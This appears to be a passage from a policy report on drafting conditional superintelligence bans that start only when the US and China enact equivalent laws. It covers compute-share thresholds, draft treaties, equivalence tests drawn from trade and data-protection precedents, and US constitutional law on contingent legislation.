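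Two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Under this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if a proof of P exists, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If a proof of P existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this implication, so by the theorem it can prove P, and both programs find the proof. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as the proof system is sound.

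A trigger that depends on a foreign ban being in force resembles running the opponent's program, while one that depends on the text of the foreign law resembles FairBot. But courts do not apply Löb's theorem, and a judge faced with two laws that each take effect only when the other does could reasonably conclude that neither had. Legislatures can also repeal their laws, whereas FairBot's code is fixed. Drafters therefore need to write a solution to these problems into the clause.

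### Which states a computing threshold would include

Computing power is the closest equivalent, for superintelligence, to the emissions that Kyoto used in its threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States. About 10% has gone to China, including chips that China makes itself, and about 18% to all other countries.

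| Threshold | Slack | States with a veto | Could the ban start without China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45 points | United States | Yes, the United States is enough |
| 80% | 20 points | United States | Yes, with 8 points from other countries |
| 95% | 5 points | United States, China and any other state above 5% | No |

Copying Kyoto's rule would leave China out. China would have a veto only if the threshold were above about 90%, and at that level several countries that host few data centres could also block the ban by refusing together.

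The threshold needed to include China depends on how chips are counted. Epoch AI's 72% is based on where the chips are. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, also from Epoch AI, counts them by owner and finds that Chinese companies held just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. By that measure the threshold would have to be about 95% to include China. Data centres that American companies build abroad count for the host country by location and for the United States by ownership. Smuggling makes the figures more uncertain, since Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips were smuggled into China through 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's computing power. No legislature should let the start of a criminal law depend on a figure this uncertain.

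Freezing the shares at one date, as the Kyoto Protocol did with 1990, would at least let everyone calculate the totals in advance. But the figures would soon be out of date, since China's share by ownership has already been falling.

The power used to train the most advanced models is more concentrated than total power. Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's database of notable models shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the power used to train these models. A law could use this measure to identify the states that matter, but naming them gets the same result without any measuring.

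*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a worldwide halt, gives an idea of how much delay a clause naming only the United States and China could achieve. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, it estimates that the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

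A list of two is a sensible start, but it will become outdated. A drafter could add a criterion for latecomers, such as any state whose laboratories train a model above a stated size before the ban starts. The criterion needs a cut-off date, or a new entrant could delay a ban that was about to begin. Naming more countries in advance would mostly add vetoes. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that produce them. Both matter a great deal for enforcement, but neither is racing to build superintelligence, so there is little reason to let either block the ban.

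Naming the United States and China gives a veto to an American government that opposes any such ban, and it lets China ask for something in return, as Russia did over Kyoto. The obvious request would be an end to American controls on chip exports. A drafter who believes that the danger falls each time a country stops developing superintelligence could let the ban start when either the United States or China stops. That makes a start more likely, but Britain could then have to halt while the other country continued.

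### What the draft treaties require

A country that makes its law depend on a treaty, rather than on other countries passing similar laws, has to consider how easily the treaty could enter into force. None of the fifteen articles in MIRI's draft treaty sets out how many states must ratify it, or which ones. Yet several of its deadlines run from entry into force. Parties would have 120 days from that date to bring every large group of AI chips into monitored facilities, and the first review conference would follow after three years.

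*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is structured on the assumption that both leading powers, the United States and China, have joined. They would be the first members of its executive council, which acts only by consensus, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve any training run above 10^22 operations in person and in writing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) accordingly describes a deal between the two that other countries join later.

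If governments adopted the text as it stands, it would enter into force only once every state that negotiated it had consented to be bound. That is the default under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties for a treaty with no rule of its own. A treaty negotiated by two states would need two ratifications, but one negotiated by 60 would need all 60, so more states could block it than can block the test-ban treaty. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also has no entry-into-force article, and it is more exposed to this problem because it plans a council of 15 members, which suggests a much larger negotiation.

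*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, and Akash Wasil, would enter into force 60 days after only two states had ratified it. They could be any two states, even ones without an AI laboratory. A low threshold lets meetings and institutions start early, and a state that ratified later would be bound 30 days after doing so. But it doesn't protect a country that fears stopping alone. If a national ban took effect once "a treaty prohibiting superintelligence" entered into force, ratification by two small states could trigger it. The clause should instead name the United States and China and require the treaty to be in force for both.

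### How long each precedent took

Kyoto and Montreal are the only conditional measures in the table below that have taken effect. These well-known precedents are not a fair sample, because people remember the treaties that got stuck, and plenty of agreements with modest thresholds take effect within a year or two. Still, even Montreal's wait of more than 15 months was longer than the six months that MIRI's authors thought an American pause would gain. Waiting times are measured from adoption or signature, except for the compact, where they start when Maryland became the first state to join. For measures still waiting, the count runs to December 2026.

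| Measure | Condition | Adopted | Took effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 11 ratifications with two thirds of consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1 year 3 months |
| Test-ban treaty | 44 listed states | September 1996 | Not in force | 30 years so far |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties with 55% of emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
| Popular vote compact | 270 electoral votes | April 2007 | Not in effect | 19 years so far |
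| Connecticut labelling law | Four states, one bordering, and over 20 million people | June 2013 | Never | Overtaken by federal law after 3 years |
| Maine labelling law | Five contiguous states | January 2014 | Never | Expired after 4 years |
| Vermont labelling law | None | May 2014 | July 2016 | 2 years 2 months |

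## Defining an equivalent foreign law

After naming the United States and China, a drafter still has to set the equivalence standard, the test each country's law must pass. If a clause asks only for "an equivalent law", whoever applies it has to decide what counts as equivalent. In trade and data protection, governments have argued for decades over similar words, such as "comparable" and "adequate".

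### Same text, same effect or same result

| Standard | What the certifier examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Same text | The wording of the two laws | A state can copy the words and never enforce them |
| Same effect | What the foreign law should achieve, given its penalties, regulations and inspectors | The certifier has to use judgement, and can misuse it |
| Same result in practice | Inspections, prosecutions and closed projects | Evidence takes years to collect, and a state can hide it |

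The popular vote compact uses a same-text test, counting only states that have enacted it in substantially the same form. That works among American states, which share a constitution and a legal vocabulary. Between countries, even a faithfully translated law can have different effects, because courts, police powers and punishments differ.

A same-result test can't easily start a ban, because if each country's law depends on the other's taking effect, neither has produced any results to examine. Success is also hard to observe, since it means that nobody has built a superintelligence, and the certifier would have to rely on indirect evidence such as records of chip use. The test is more useful once both bans are in force and the certifier is deciding whether the other state still complies. For the start of a ban, a drafter is mostly choosing between comparing the laws' text and comparing their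 effect, a choice that was also central to a long trade dispute over shrimp.

### Shrimp and turtles

Shrimp trawlers drown sea turtles that swim into their nets. In 1987 the US government began requiring American trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, grids that guide turtles out through a flap while the shrimp stay in the net. American fishermen then had to compete with foreign boats that didn't have to use them.

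In 1989, Congress passed section 609 of Public Law 101-162, which banned imports of shrimp caught with equipment that harms sea turtles unless the president certified the exporting country each year. To qualify, a country needed both a regulatory programme "comparable" to the American one and a comparable rate of accidental turtle capture. It could also qualify if its fishing grounds posed no threat to turtles.

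Officials applied this almost as a requirement that the foreign law have the same text as the American one. By 1996, a country whose trawlers fished in waters with turtles had to require, in practice, the same devices as the United States. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and its Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, ruled on the case in October 1998.

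The Appellate Body accepted the American aim, since trade rules let a country restrict imports to conserve exhaustible natural resources, and it counted sea turtles among them. But it objected to how the United States applied the ban. American officials required other governments to adopt "essentially the same" programme without asking whether it suited conditions in their waters. They also turned away shrimp caught with approved devices if the boats had fished in the waters of an uncertified country.

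Procedure also counted against the United States. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not seriously tried to negotiate one with the four complainants. It gave Caribbean and western Atlantic countries three years to adapt and other countries about four months. Countries that failed certification got no formal hearing, written reasons or appeal.

The United States kept section 609 and revised the guidelines in 1999. A country could then qualify without excluder devices if it showed that its programme was "comparable in effectiveness". Malaysia complained again and lost in October 2001. The Appellate Body held that the new test was flexible enough, and that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement. It reasoned that requiring an agreement would have given any country in the talks a veto over the American measure.

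These rulings apply to trade measures. A British criminal ban that takes effect only once an American law does restricts no imports, so WTO law would not stop Parliament from demanding identical wording. WTO law would matter if the ban also closed the British market to foreign AI or blocked chip exports. Even where WTO law does not apply, a clause that required the British definition of superintelligence word for word could reject a stricter foreign ban, just as the requirement for one particular device excluded shrimp caught without harming turtles.

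A country can still fail the flexible test. Mexico required turtle excluder devices by law, but in 2021 the State Department withdrew the country's certification for about six months because its protection of turtles had fallen below the American standard in practice.

### Judging 2,500 fisheries

Comparability tests take a lot of work when many countries have to pass them. The US Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972 bans imports of fish caught in ways that kill or seriously injure more whales, dolphins and seals than American standards allow. The government had no general system for enforcing the ban until 2016, when the National Marine Fisheries Service issued a rule that adopted the shrimp formula. Under the rule, each exporting fishery needs a finding that its country's programme for regulating it is comparable in effectiveness to the American one.

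The agency gave exporters five years to prepare and then extended the exemption three times. Environmental groups sued, and the settlement required decisions by September 2025. The agency then announced its findings on about 2,500 fisheries in 135 nations. It refused 240 of them, in 46 nations, and barred their fish from the United States from 1 January 2026.

A conditional ban that names two states needs only two findings, but those findings could still take too long. Nine years passed between the rule and the decisions, even though the exporting countries wanted access to the American market and so had reason to supply data. A law that sets no deadline for the certifier could stall in the same way.

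Judging each fishery separately also let the agency accept most of a country's fleet and refuse the rest. An AI certifier may find a similar mixture, such as a state that bans its companies from building superintelligence but exempts its army. Partial approval makes sense for fisheries, but a single exempt laboratory could cause the disaster that a superintelligence ban is meant to prevent, so the clause should make any such exemption a ground for refusal.

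### Data protection findings that courts struck down

Under Article 45 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies may send personal data freely to a country if the European Commission has found that the country ensures an "adequate" level of protection. The Commission must consider the country's laws, its intelligence agencies' access to data, its regulators and the remedies open to individuals. It must review each finding at least every four years, and it can suspend or repeal one. By the start of 2026 it had approved fewer than 20 countries and territories.

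The United States has needed three separate findings. Under the first, the Safe Harbour decision of 2000, American companies could receive European data if they promised to follow a list of privacy principles. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, challenged Facebook's transfers after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. In October 2015, in Schrems I, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the decision because the Commission had looked at what companies promised and had not established that American law protected the data from the government. The court held that "adequate" meant protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's own. The foreign country could use different means, but they had to work in practice.

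Its replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted from 2016 to July 2020, when the court found in Schrems II that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no independent tribunal to turn to.

The court struck down Safe Harbour when more than 4,000 companies were using it and Privacy Shield when more than 5,000 were, with no transition period in either case. Most companies switched to standard contract clauses approved by the Commission, which could not stop American intelligence agencies from obtaining the data. In 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send data to the United States under those clauses after Schrems II.

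A third finding, the Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it, arguing that the new American review court for complaints was not independent and that bulk data collection had too few checks. The General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice the following month. In January 2025 President Trump had removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog the Commission had relied on, which left it unable to take formal decisions. But the General Court judged the finding on the facts of 2023, so it could uphold it without deciding whether American protection was still good enough.

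If a court annulled the certificate that had brought a superintelligence ban into force, people convicted under the ban could argue that they had broken no law. Laboratories could restart at once while the other country was still bound, and its government might reasonably see this as defection. Since 2022, courts in England and Wales have been able to delay the effect of quashing a government decision or limit it to the future, but they don't have to. A drafter could protect the ban by allowing only a few weeks to challenge a certificate and by keeping the ban in force for, say, six months after an annulment, so that the certifier could decide again.

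### The export rule in the data centre moratorium

Section 4 of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, an American bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026, would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country that lacks "comparable" laws. It would also ban re-exports to such a country and transfers within it.

The US would compare foreign laws with laws that Congress has not yet passed, and would have to pass before data centre construction could resume. These laws would require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI and ensure that the wealth AI companies generate is "shared with the people of the United States". They would also require new data centres to create union jobs without raising electricity bills or receiving subsidies. None of these conditions would prohibit superintelligence, so a country could meet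 them all and pass the test while still developing it. A country that banned superintelligence could fail because it subsidised its data centres.

The bill also gives the commerce secretary no criteria for "comparable", leaving unclear whether a country must match every item or whether wealth shared with its own citizens would count. It provides for no hearing, no phase-in and no date for reviewing a decision. The export ban would start on the day of enactment, when hardly any country could qualify, so Britain and the Netherlands would probably lose access to American chips along with China. The law that ended the construction moratorium would not end the export ban unless Congress said so.

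The shrimp rulings suggest that other countries could challenge this rule at the WTO, although Washington would probably defend it on national security grounds. Section 609, the US law at issue in those rulings, at least listed what a country had to show, and officials still applied it too rigidly.

An Illinois General Assembly bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, names the foreign rules it accepts, so nobody would have to assess whether they are equivalent to the state's own. An AI developer that agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements would count as complying with the Illinois requirements. But if the EU weakened its requirements, Illinois would accept the weaker version without a vote. A superintelligence ban could name a foreign law in the same way, provided it named a particular version and lapsed or went to review if the other state amended that law.

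### Testing the UK and US bills against each other

The British and American superintelligence bills should be an easy case for judging equivalence, since they appeared in the same month and their sponsors had similar aims. Suppose each country had passed its bill and would start its ban only if the other's law was equivalent.

| | British draft | US bill | Would the US bill satisfy Britain? | Would the British draft satisfy the US? |
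|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned systems | Systems that could seriously damage national security by defeating the state's authorities | Systems that beat people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Probably | No |
| Precursors | Precautions on dangerous skills, and a ban on automating AI research | A pause on large systems, then charters, and limits on dangerous capabilities | Partly | Partly |
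| Maximum penalties | Life in prison; the greater of £18 million or 10% of turnover | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Yes | Yes |
| Government laboratories | Covered | Unclear | Doubtful | Yes |
| Work abroad | Covered only if a substantial part happens in the UK | Probably not covered | Yes | Yes |

The American definition of superintelligence is broader than the British one because it also covers systems that outperform people but stay under control. The British definition could catch a few systems that the American one misses, such as a specialised hacking system that could disable the police but do little else. In the summary by Sanders and Casar, though, disempowering humanity includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", which is close to the British idea. Each definition refers to its own state, so both laws would fail a strict same-text test on that point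 alone.

Both bills list weapons design, manipulation of people and hacking as precursors. Only the British draft, published by ControlAI, lists the ability to obtain money independently. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering training data, and deliberately improving one would count as helping to develop superintelligence. The British ban on automating AI research has no clear American counterpart, although it overlaps with self-modification, which is on the American list.

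It is less clear how strict the American list is. Roll Call reports that Casar described it as a ban, while Stan reports that the bill's section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. Current systems can already do some of the things on the list. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If the list is a ban, some products on sale in Britain would be illegal in America, and an American certifier could hardly call the British law equivalent.

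Penalties are the easiest item. A life sentence and a 20-year sentence are both severe enough to deter most researchers, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the 20-year maximum applies only in some cases. For a company with a worldwide turnover of £300 billion, the British fine could reach £30 billion. Dissolving the company would cost it more, but a British court would also have to order the destruction of the model and the hardware used to build it, apart from anything needed as evidence. Insisting on equal sentences would exclude useful partners without improving safety.

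**Government laboratories.** The British draft binds the Crown. The American summary prohibits any "person or entity" from developing superintelligence, and American courts generally presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. If the Pentagon remained free to build superintelligence, Britain would have stopped its own armed forces in return for a ban that covered only American companies. This gap is the most likely to justify a British refusal to treat the American law as equivalent.

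**Reach.** Under clause 38 of the British draft, a London team that designed a system and trained it in a Texan data centre would probably commit an offence, because a substantial part of the work would have happened in the United Kingdom. The same company could legally move the whole project to a third country. American courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States, and the sponsors' summary does not override this. The two laws would therefore match on reach, but a company from either country could avoid both. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act of 1996 closed a similar gap by covering British nationals and companies anywhere in the world.

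Under a same-effect test, the American bill would count as equivalent to the British one if it bound the federal government, but the British bill would not count as equivalent to the American one. The American ban would not take effect because the British law was too narrow, and the British ban would not take effect because the American ban had not, or could not. Two allies that both wanted to halt superintelligence could end up with no ban in force.

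Comparing whole Acts causes this problem, so each law could instead briefly describe the core prohibition and require the other country to match only that. The core could cover only systems capable of escaping the control of the state's authorities, which both bills already prohibit. The United States could keep its broader definition, its pause and its charters without requiring Britain to match them for its law to count as equivalent.

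### Countries that legislate by administrative rule

A trigger that required a statute would fit China badly, because its government has regulated AI since 2021 largely through agency rules. Seven agencies jointly issued the 2023 measures on generative AI, which cover services offered to the public and exempt research that has not reached the public. A Chinese prohibition on superintelligence could take the same form, or come partly through licences and instructions to companies.

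Administrative measures can work quickly. In 2021 Chinese authorities shut down cryptocurrency mining through a series of official notices, without a new statute. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China's share of global Bitcoin mining fell from about two thirds in 2020 to zero in July 2021. By September it was back above 20%, apparently because miners had hidden their locations. Under a test based on the text of foreign law, the notices might not have counted. A test based on results would have found full compliance in July and large-scale evasion two months later.

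Administrative rules, however, cannot create crimes or prison sentences, which China's Legislation Law reserves for statutes passed by the National People's Congress or its standing committee. An agency rule could fine a laboratory or close it, but a trigger that required prison sentences would in effect require a statute. That requirement might even be harder for the United States to meet than for China, because Congress often fails to pass bills that have wide support, while China's legislature rarely rejects what the leadership proposes.

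The export rule in the Moratorium Act handles this point well, as it accepts "statutes or regulations". A clause for a British conditional ban could combine that with the core prohibition:

> A foreign state's measure is equivalent if it is binding and published, whatever its legal form, and prohibits everyone in that state, including its government and armed forces, from developing a system that could escape the control of the state's authorities. The state must have inspectors and penalties capable of enforcing the prohibition. Differences in wording or type of penalty are not grounds for refusing to recognize a measure as equivalent.

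Requiring a measure to be published would exclude secret instructions, which a foreign certifier could not check and Beijing could withdraw unnoticed. An American executive order would qualify, although the next president could revoke it on the first day in office. To make measures more durable, a drafter could also require each state to give six months' notice of repeal.

### Equal text and unequal burden

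Identically worded bans can affect two countries very differently if one is ahead in developing superintelligence. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, that the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and that halting together is worth 4 to each country. Racing is then worth 8 on average to the leader and 2 to the follower, so identical bans would leave the leader 4 worse off and the follower 2 better off.

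This changes if racing also brings a 10% chance of a disaster that scores −50 for both. The leader's average score falls to 2.2 and the follower's to −3.2, so both now do better by halting, though the follower still has more to gain.

A country that is behind could object that a ban preserves its rival's lead, since the rival keeps its chips, its engineers and whatever it has built below the prohibited level. Limits on computing power widen the gap, because the country with better training methods gets more out of the same allowance. If American methods were three times as efficient as Chinese ones, Chinese laboratories would need 3 × 10^25 operations to match what American laboratories could do under a common cap of 10^25. A flat prohibition on superintelligence avoids the problem of unequal efficiency because no country may build it.

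Governments have sometimes written unequal terms into treaties to reflect unequal positions. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 instead favored the stronger powers, letting Britain and the United States keep larger battleship fleets than Japan in a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

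Letting the certifier weigh how much each country gives up would be risky. A British minister who could refuse because the American sacrifice was too small would have grounds as open-ended as the "serious harm" that senators wrote into the Byrd-Hagel resolution. Countries can bargain over compensation, such as access to chips or shared research, before they pass their laws. The equivalence test should cover only whether the other state has prohibited the same dangerous thing and can enforce the prohibition.

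## Choosing who certifies the condition under US law

In the United States, the choice of certifier raises a constitutional question as well as a practical one. Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, so opponents could argue that if a ban starts only when the President certifies a condition, the President is making the law. American lawyers call such statutes contingent legislation, and the Supreme Court has accepted them since 1813. The first case involved a trade ban with a trigger much like those discussed in this report. The President had certified that the condition was met, though France had given him very little reason to do so.

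### Macon's Bill and the Cadore letter

During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain and France each seized American merchant ships to stop them trading with the other. In March 1809 Congress banned imports from both countries and let the President lift the ban for whichever country stopped the seizures. The British envoy, David Erskine, soon promised that Britain would withdraw its orders on 10 June, and President James Madison reopened trade with Britain because of that promise. London then disowned Erskine, and in August 1809 Madison had to announce in a proclamation, *Renewal of Trade*, that the orders were still in place.

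Congress tried again in May 1810 with Macon's Bill No. 2, which reopened trade with Britain and France but kept the ban as a threat. If either country stopped violating American neutral trade before 3 March 1811, the President was to proclaim it. The other country then had three months to stop its own violations, or the ban would revive against that country alone.

On 5 August 1810 the French foreign minister, Jean-Baptiste de Champagny, duc de Cadore, wrote to the American minister in Paris that the French decrees "are revoked" and would have no effect after 1 November. His condition was that either Britain withdraw its orders or the United States make Britain respect American rights, as Macon's Bill envisaged. Macon's Bill required France to act first, but France expected the United States to act in return for a promise.

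Napoleon issued no decree of repeal that autumn. The naval historian Alfred Thayer Mahan, in *Sea Power in its Relations to the War of 1812* (1905), concluded from Napoleon's memoranda that he deliberately sought to avoid a formal revocation. This left Napoleon free to claim later either that he had revoked the decrees or that he had not. According to the history site Emerson Kent, on the day of the letter he also signed a secret order condemning American ships already in French hands.

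Madison accepted the letter and, on 2 November, one day after the promised date, proclaimed that France had revoked its decrees, because this had been "officially made known" to his government. On 1 December, French customs officers at Bordeaux seized an American ship under the same decrees. The French government then told its prize court to hold that ship and any others like it until after 2 February 1811, when the American ban on British goods was due to start.

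Britain did not believe the letter either. In its official reply, printed in the government's journal, The Gazette, it called the repeal a pretence and pointed out that France had never published a decree. In May 1812 the American chargé d'affaires in London presented one dated April 1811, which is reproduced in *Papers Relating to America*. The United States declared war on Britain a month later, partly over the British orders, which London was about to suspend.

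Madison mistook a promise for performance. The bill required France to actually stop violating neutral trade, and one day was too short a time to find out whether it had. He should also have been suspicious of the document's form. Mahan notes that Napoleon had proclaimed the original decree in his own name as a fundamental law of the empire, while the supposed repeal was a paragraph in a minister's letter. A foreign ministry statement that Beijing had halted superintelligence development would have the same defect. A clause that accepts only binding, published measures would exclude such a statement, and it could also make the certifier wait perhaps 60 days for evidence that officials are enforcing the measure.

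Mahan also suggests why able men misread the letter. The American ministers in Paris and London each stood to gain a personal triumph from a repeal. A president who has spent months negotiating a halt would have a similar reason to believe he had secured one.

### The cargo of the Aurora

The brig Aurora sailed from Liverpool in December 1810 and reached New Orleans in February 1811, after the ban had revived, and the government confiscated its cargo. The claimant's lawyer, Joseph Ingersoll, argued that Congress had given a presidential proclamation the force of law. He also argued that a merchant loading goods in December could not have known whether Britain would give way before February. The government replied that Congress had only specified what evidence would bring its own law into effect.

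In the Supreme Court's *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora v. United States* (1813), Justice William Johnson sided with the government. He saw "no sufficient reason" why Congress could not revive a law "either expressly or conditionally". He did not really answer the complaint about notice, ruling only that the ban had full force from 2 February. Notice matters more for a ban that can send people to prison. A superintelligence statute should leave a fixed interval between the certificate and the first day of criminal liability, so that a laboratory in the middle of a training run has time to stop.

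*The Orono* (1812), a less famous case, is at least as useful to a drafter. It was decided in the federal circuit court in Massachusetts and concerned Madison's two proclamations of 1809. Justice Joseph Story refused to consider whether the President had reopened trade by mistake, because Congress had left that decision to him. But he held that the August proclamation, which was meant to close trade again, had no legal effect, because the Act gave the President power to lift the ban but not to reimpose it.

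A mistaken certificate would therefore probably stand, and a president who regretted it could not withdraw it unless the statute provided a way. Congress could still step in, as it did in March 1811, when doubts about the French repeal were growing and it re-enacted the ban on British goods directly. Mahan explains that members of Congress did not want to leave judges to decide whether the ban was in force.

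### Tariffs, hot oil and machine guns

The McKinley Tariff of 1890 let sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides enter the United States duty-free. Its reciprocity section required the President to suspend that privilege for any exporting country whose duties on American goods he deemed "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable", and rates already fixed in the Act would then apply. The Chicago retailer Marshall Field and other importers argued that this delegation made the whole tariff void.

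They lost in Field v. Clark (1892). Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Congress could not give away its legislative power, but held that it had not done so. Congress had decided what the duties would be and in what event they would apply, and the President only had to find out whether the event had happened. Two justices objected that calling a foreign tariff unreasonable is a policy judgement. Their objection was reasonable, and it would also apply to a certifier deciding whether a Chinese measure is "equivalent". But under the majority's ruling, a trigger can involve a fair amount of judgement and still be constitutional.

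The Court went further in J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States (1928), where the President had set a new tariff rate himself by applying a formula. A 1922 law let the President raise or lower a duty by up to half to equalise the costs of producing a good at home and in the main competing country. Calvin Coolidge used it to raise the duty on barium dioxide from four to six cents a pound, and an importer sued. Chief Justice William Howard Taft held for a unanimous Court that Congress could give the President this power as long as it laid down an "intelligible principle" for him to follow.

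The Court has struck down only two statutes for lacking that principle, both in 1935, according to *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case comment in the Harvard Law Review. One of them let the President ban interstate shipment of oil pumped in excess of state quotas, and made violations a crime. In Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan, the Court objected that Congress had not specified any circumstances in which he should impose the ban. A superintelligence statute that took effect "if the President so proclaims" would have the same flaw.

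The closest precedent for a superintelligence ban came a year later, when Bolivia and Paraguay were fighting over the Chaco region. In May 1934 Congress passed a resolution to make selling arms to either country in the United States a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. The ban would take effect if the President found that it might help restore peace and, after consulting other American republics, proclaimed that finding. Franklin Roosevelt issued the proclamation the same day. Prosecutors later charged the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation with conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia, and the company argued that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to Roosevelt.

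The Supreme Court rejected that defence in United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp. (1936). Justice George Sutherland reasoned that the President represents the country abroad and has confidential sources of information, so Congress may give him more discretion in foreign affairs than at home. The Court also held that Roosevelt's lifting of the embargo in 1935, before the case was over, did not excuse offences committed while it was in force. If the same rule applied to superintelligence, a laboratory that broke the ban could still be prosecuted after a later president withdrew the certificate.

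Sutherland's broader claims about presidential power have drawn heavy criticism, and a drafter should not rely on them. The embargo concerned weapons bound for a foreign war, whereas a superintelligence ban would mostly govern what American companies do in the United States, and the trigger might be its only foreign element.

### Powers Congress cannot keep or hand over

If Congress wants to decide for itself when the ban starts, it can't do so by a vote of one chamber. Immigration law used to let either chamber overrule the Attorney General when he allowed a deportable person to stay, and in 1975 the House did this to Jagdish Chadha. In INS v. Chadha (1983), the Supreme Court held that any action by Congress that changes people's legal rights must pass both chambers and go to the President for signature or veto. A clause starting a ban when "the Senate resolves that the condition has been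 met" would almost certainly fail, and so would one that relied on both chambers without the President.

Congress also cannot give the decision to an official it controls. A 1985 budget law required automatic spending cuts whenever the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, reported too large a deficit. The Court struck this down in Bowsher v. Synar (1986) because Congress could remove the Comptroller General, who was in effect executing the law. The audit office could only advise on an AI treaty, even though it would look like a natural neutral certifier.

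Clinton v. City of New York (1998) drew a different line, between carrying out a conditional law and rewriting it. The Line Item Veto Act let the President sign a spending or tax law and then, within five days, cancel items in it. Bill Clinton cancelled a provision about New York's health funding and a tax break for farmers' cooperatives. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, compared this power with the McKinley Tariff. He reasoned that the tariff required the President to act once he found that certain events had happened after Congress voted, and that in acting he carried out Congress's policy. Clinton had looked at the same facts as Congress, was free to do nothing, and had replaced Congress's policy with his own.

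A ban that "shall" take effect once China and the United Kingdom have enacted their own is on the safe side of this line, but letting the President cancel it whenever the President thinks it unwise is closer to the other side. American sanctions laws often include waivers of this kind, which generally survive legal challenges, but a waiver that ended an entire criminal statute would be unusual.

### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

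In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court declined to tighten the rules on delegation, though for some years it had looked as if it might. Six justices upheld a fund, paid for by telephone companies, that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Under Justice Elena Kagan's opinion, Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the power it grants, and must give more guidance when the power affects the whole economy. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, concluded that the Court's interest in a stricter doctrine was fading.

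Even the justices who want a stricter doctrine have accepted contingent laws. In Gundy v. United States (2019), Justice Neil Gorsuch, citing the Aurora, wrote in dissent that once Congress has set the rule for private conduct, it can make the rule's application depend on facts the executive finds. His view matters for a criminal ban because the Court has never settled whether Congress must give more guidance when the result is a crime. It left that question open in Touby v. United States (1991), where it upheld the Attorney General's power to ban new drugs temporarily. A statute that defines the offence in full and leaves the President to decide only whether the condition has been met should satisfy either standard.

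The Supreme Court then struck down Donald Trump's tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Six justices held that an emergency power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax it. They disagreed about why, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) counts six separate opinions besides the chief justice's. Chief Justice John Roberts, with Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, observed that when Congress has let presidents set tariffs, it has done so explicitly. It has also imposed limits, such as a 15% cap and a 150-day time limit, or a requirement that officials first investigate and hold hearings.

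The same three justices still required clear statutory language even though tariffs affect foreign relations, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who dissented, would have allowed the President more room in foreign affairs. Regulating private AI companies at home is also a power of Congress, so a drafter should assume that Roberts's approach would apply. The drafter would therefore state the prohibition, the penalties, the named states and the required finding in the text. For the same reason, a president would have trouble finding authority in existing statutes to halt American laboratories.

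### The Iran certification

A valid trigger can still be a poor one, as the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015 showed. Congress passed it while the Obama administration was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Act gave Congress time to review the deal and barred the President from easing statutory sanctions in the meantime. Opponents needed a joint resolution to block the deal. In the Senate they got 58 of the 60 votes needed to end debate, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2015) records that the deadline of 17 September passed without a resolution.

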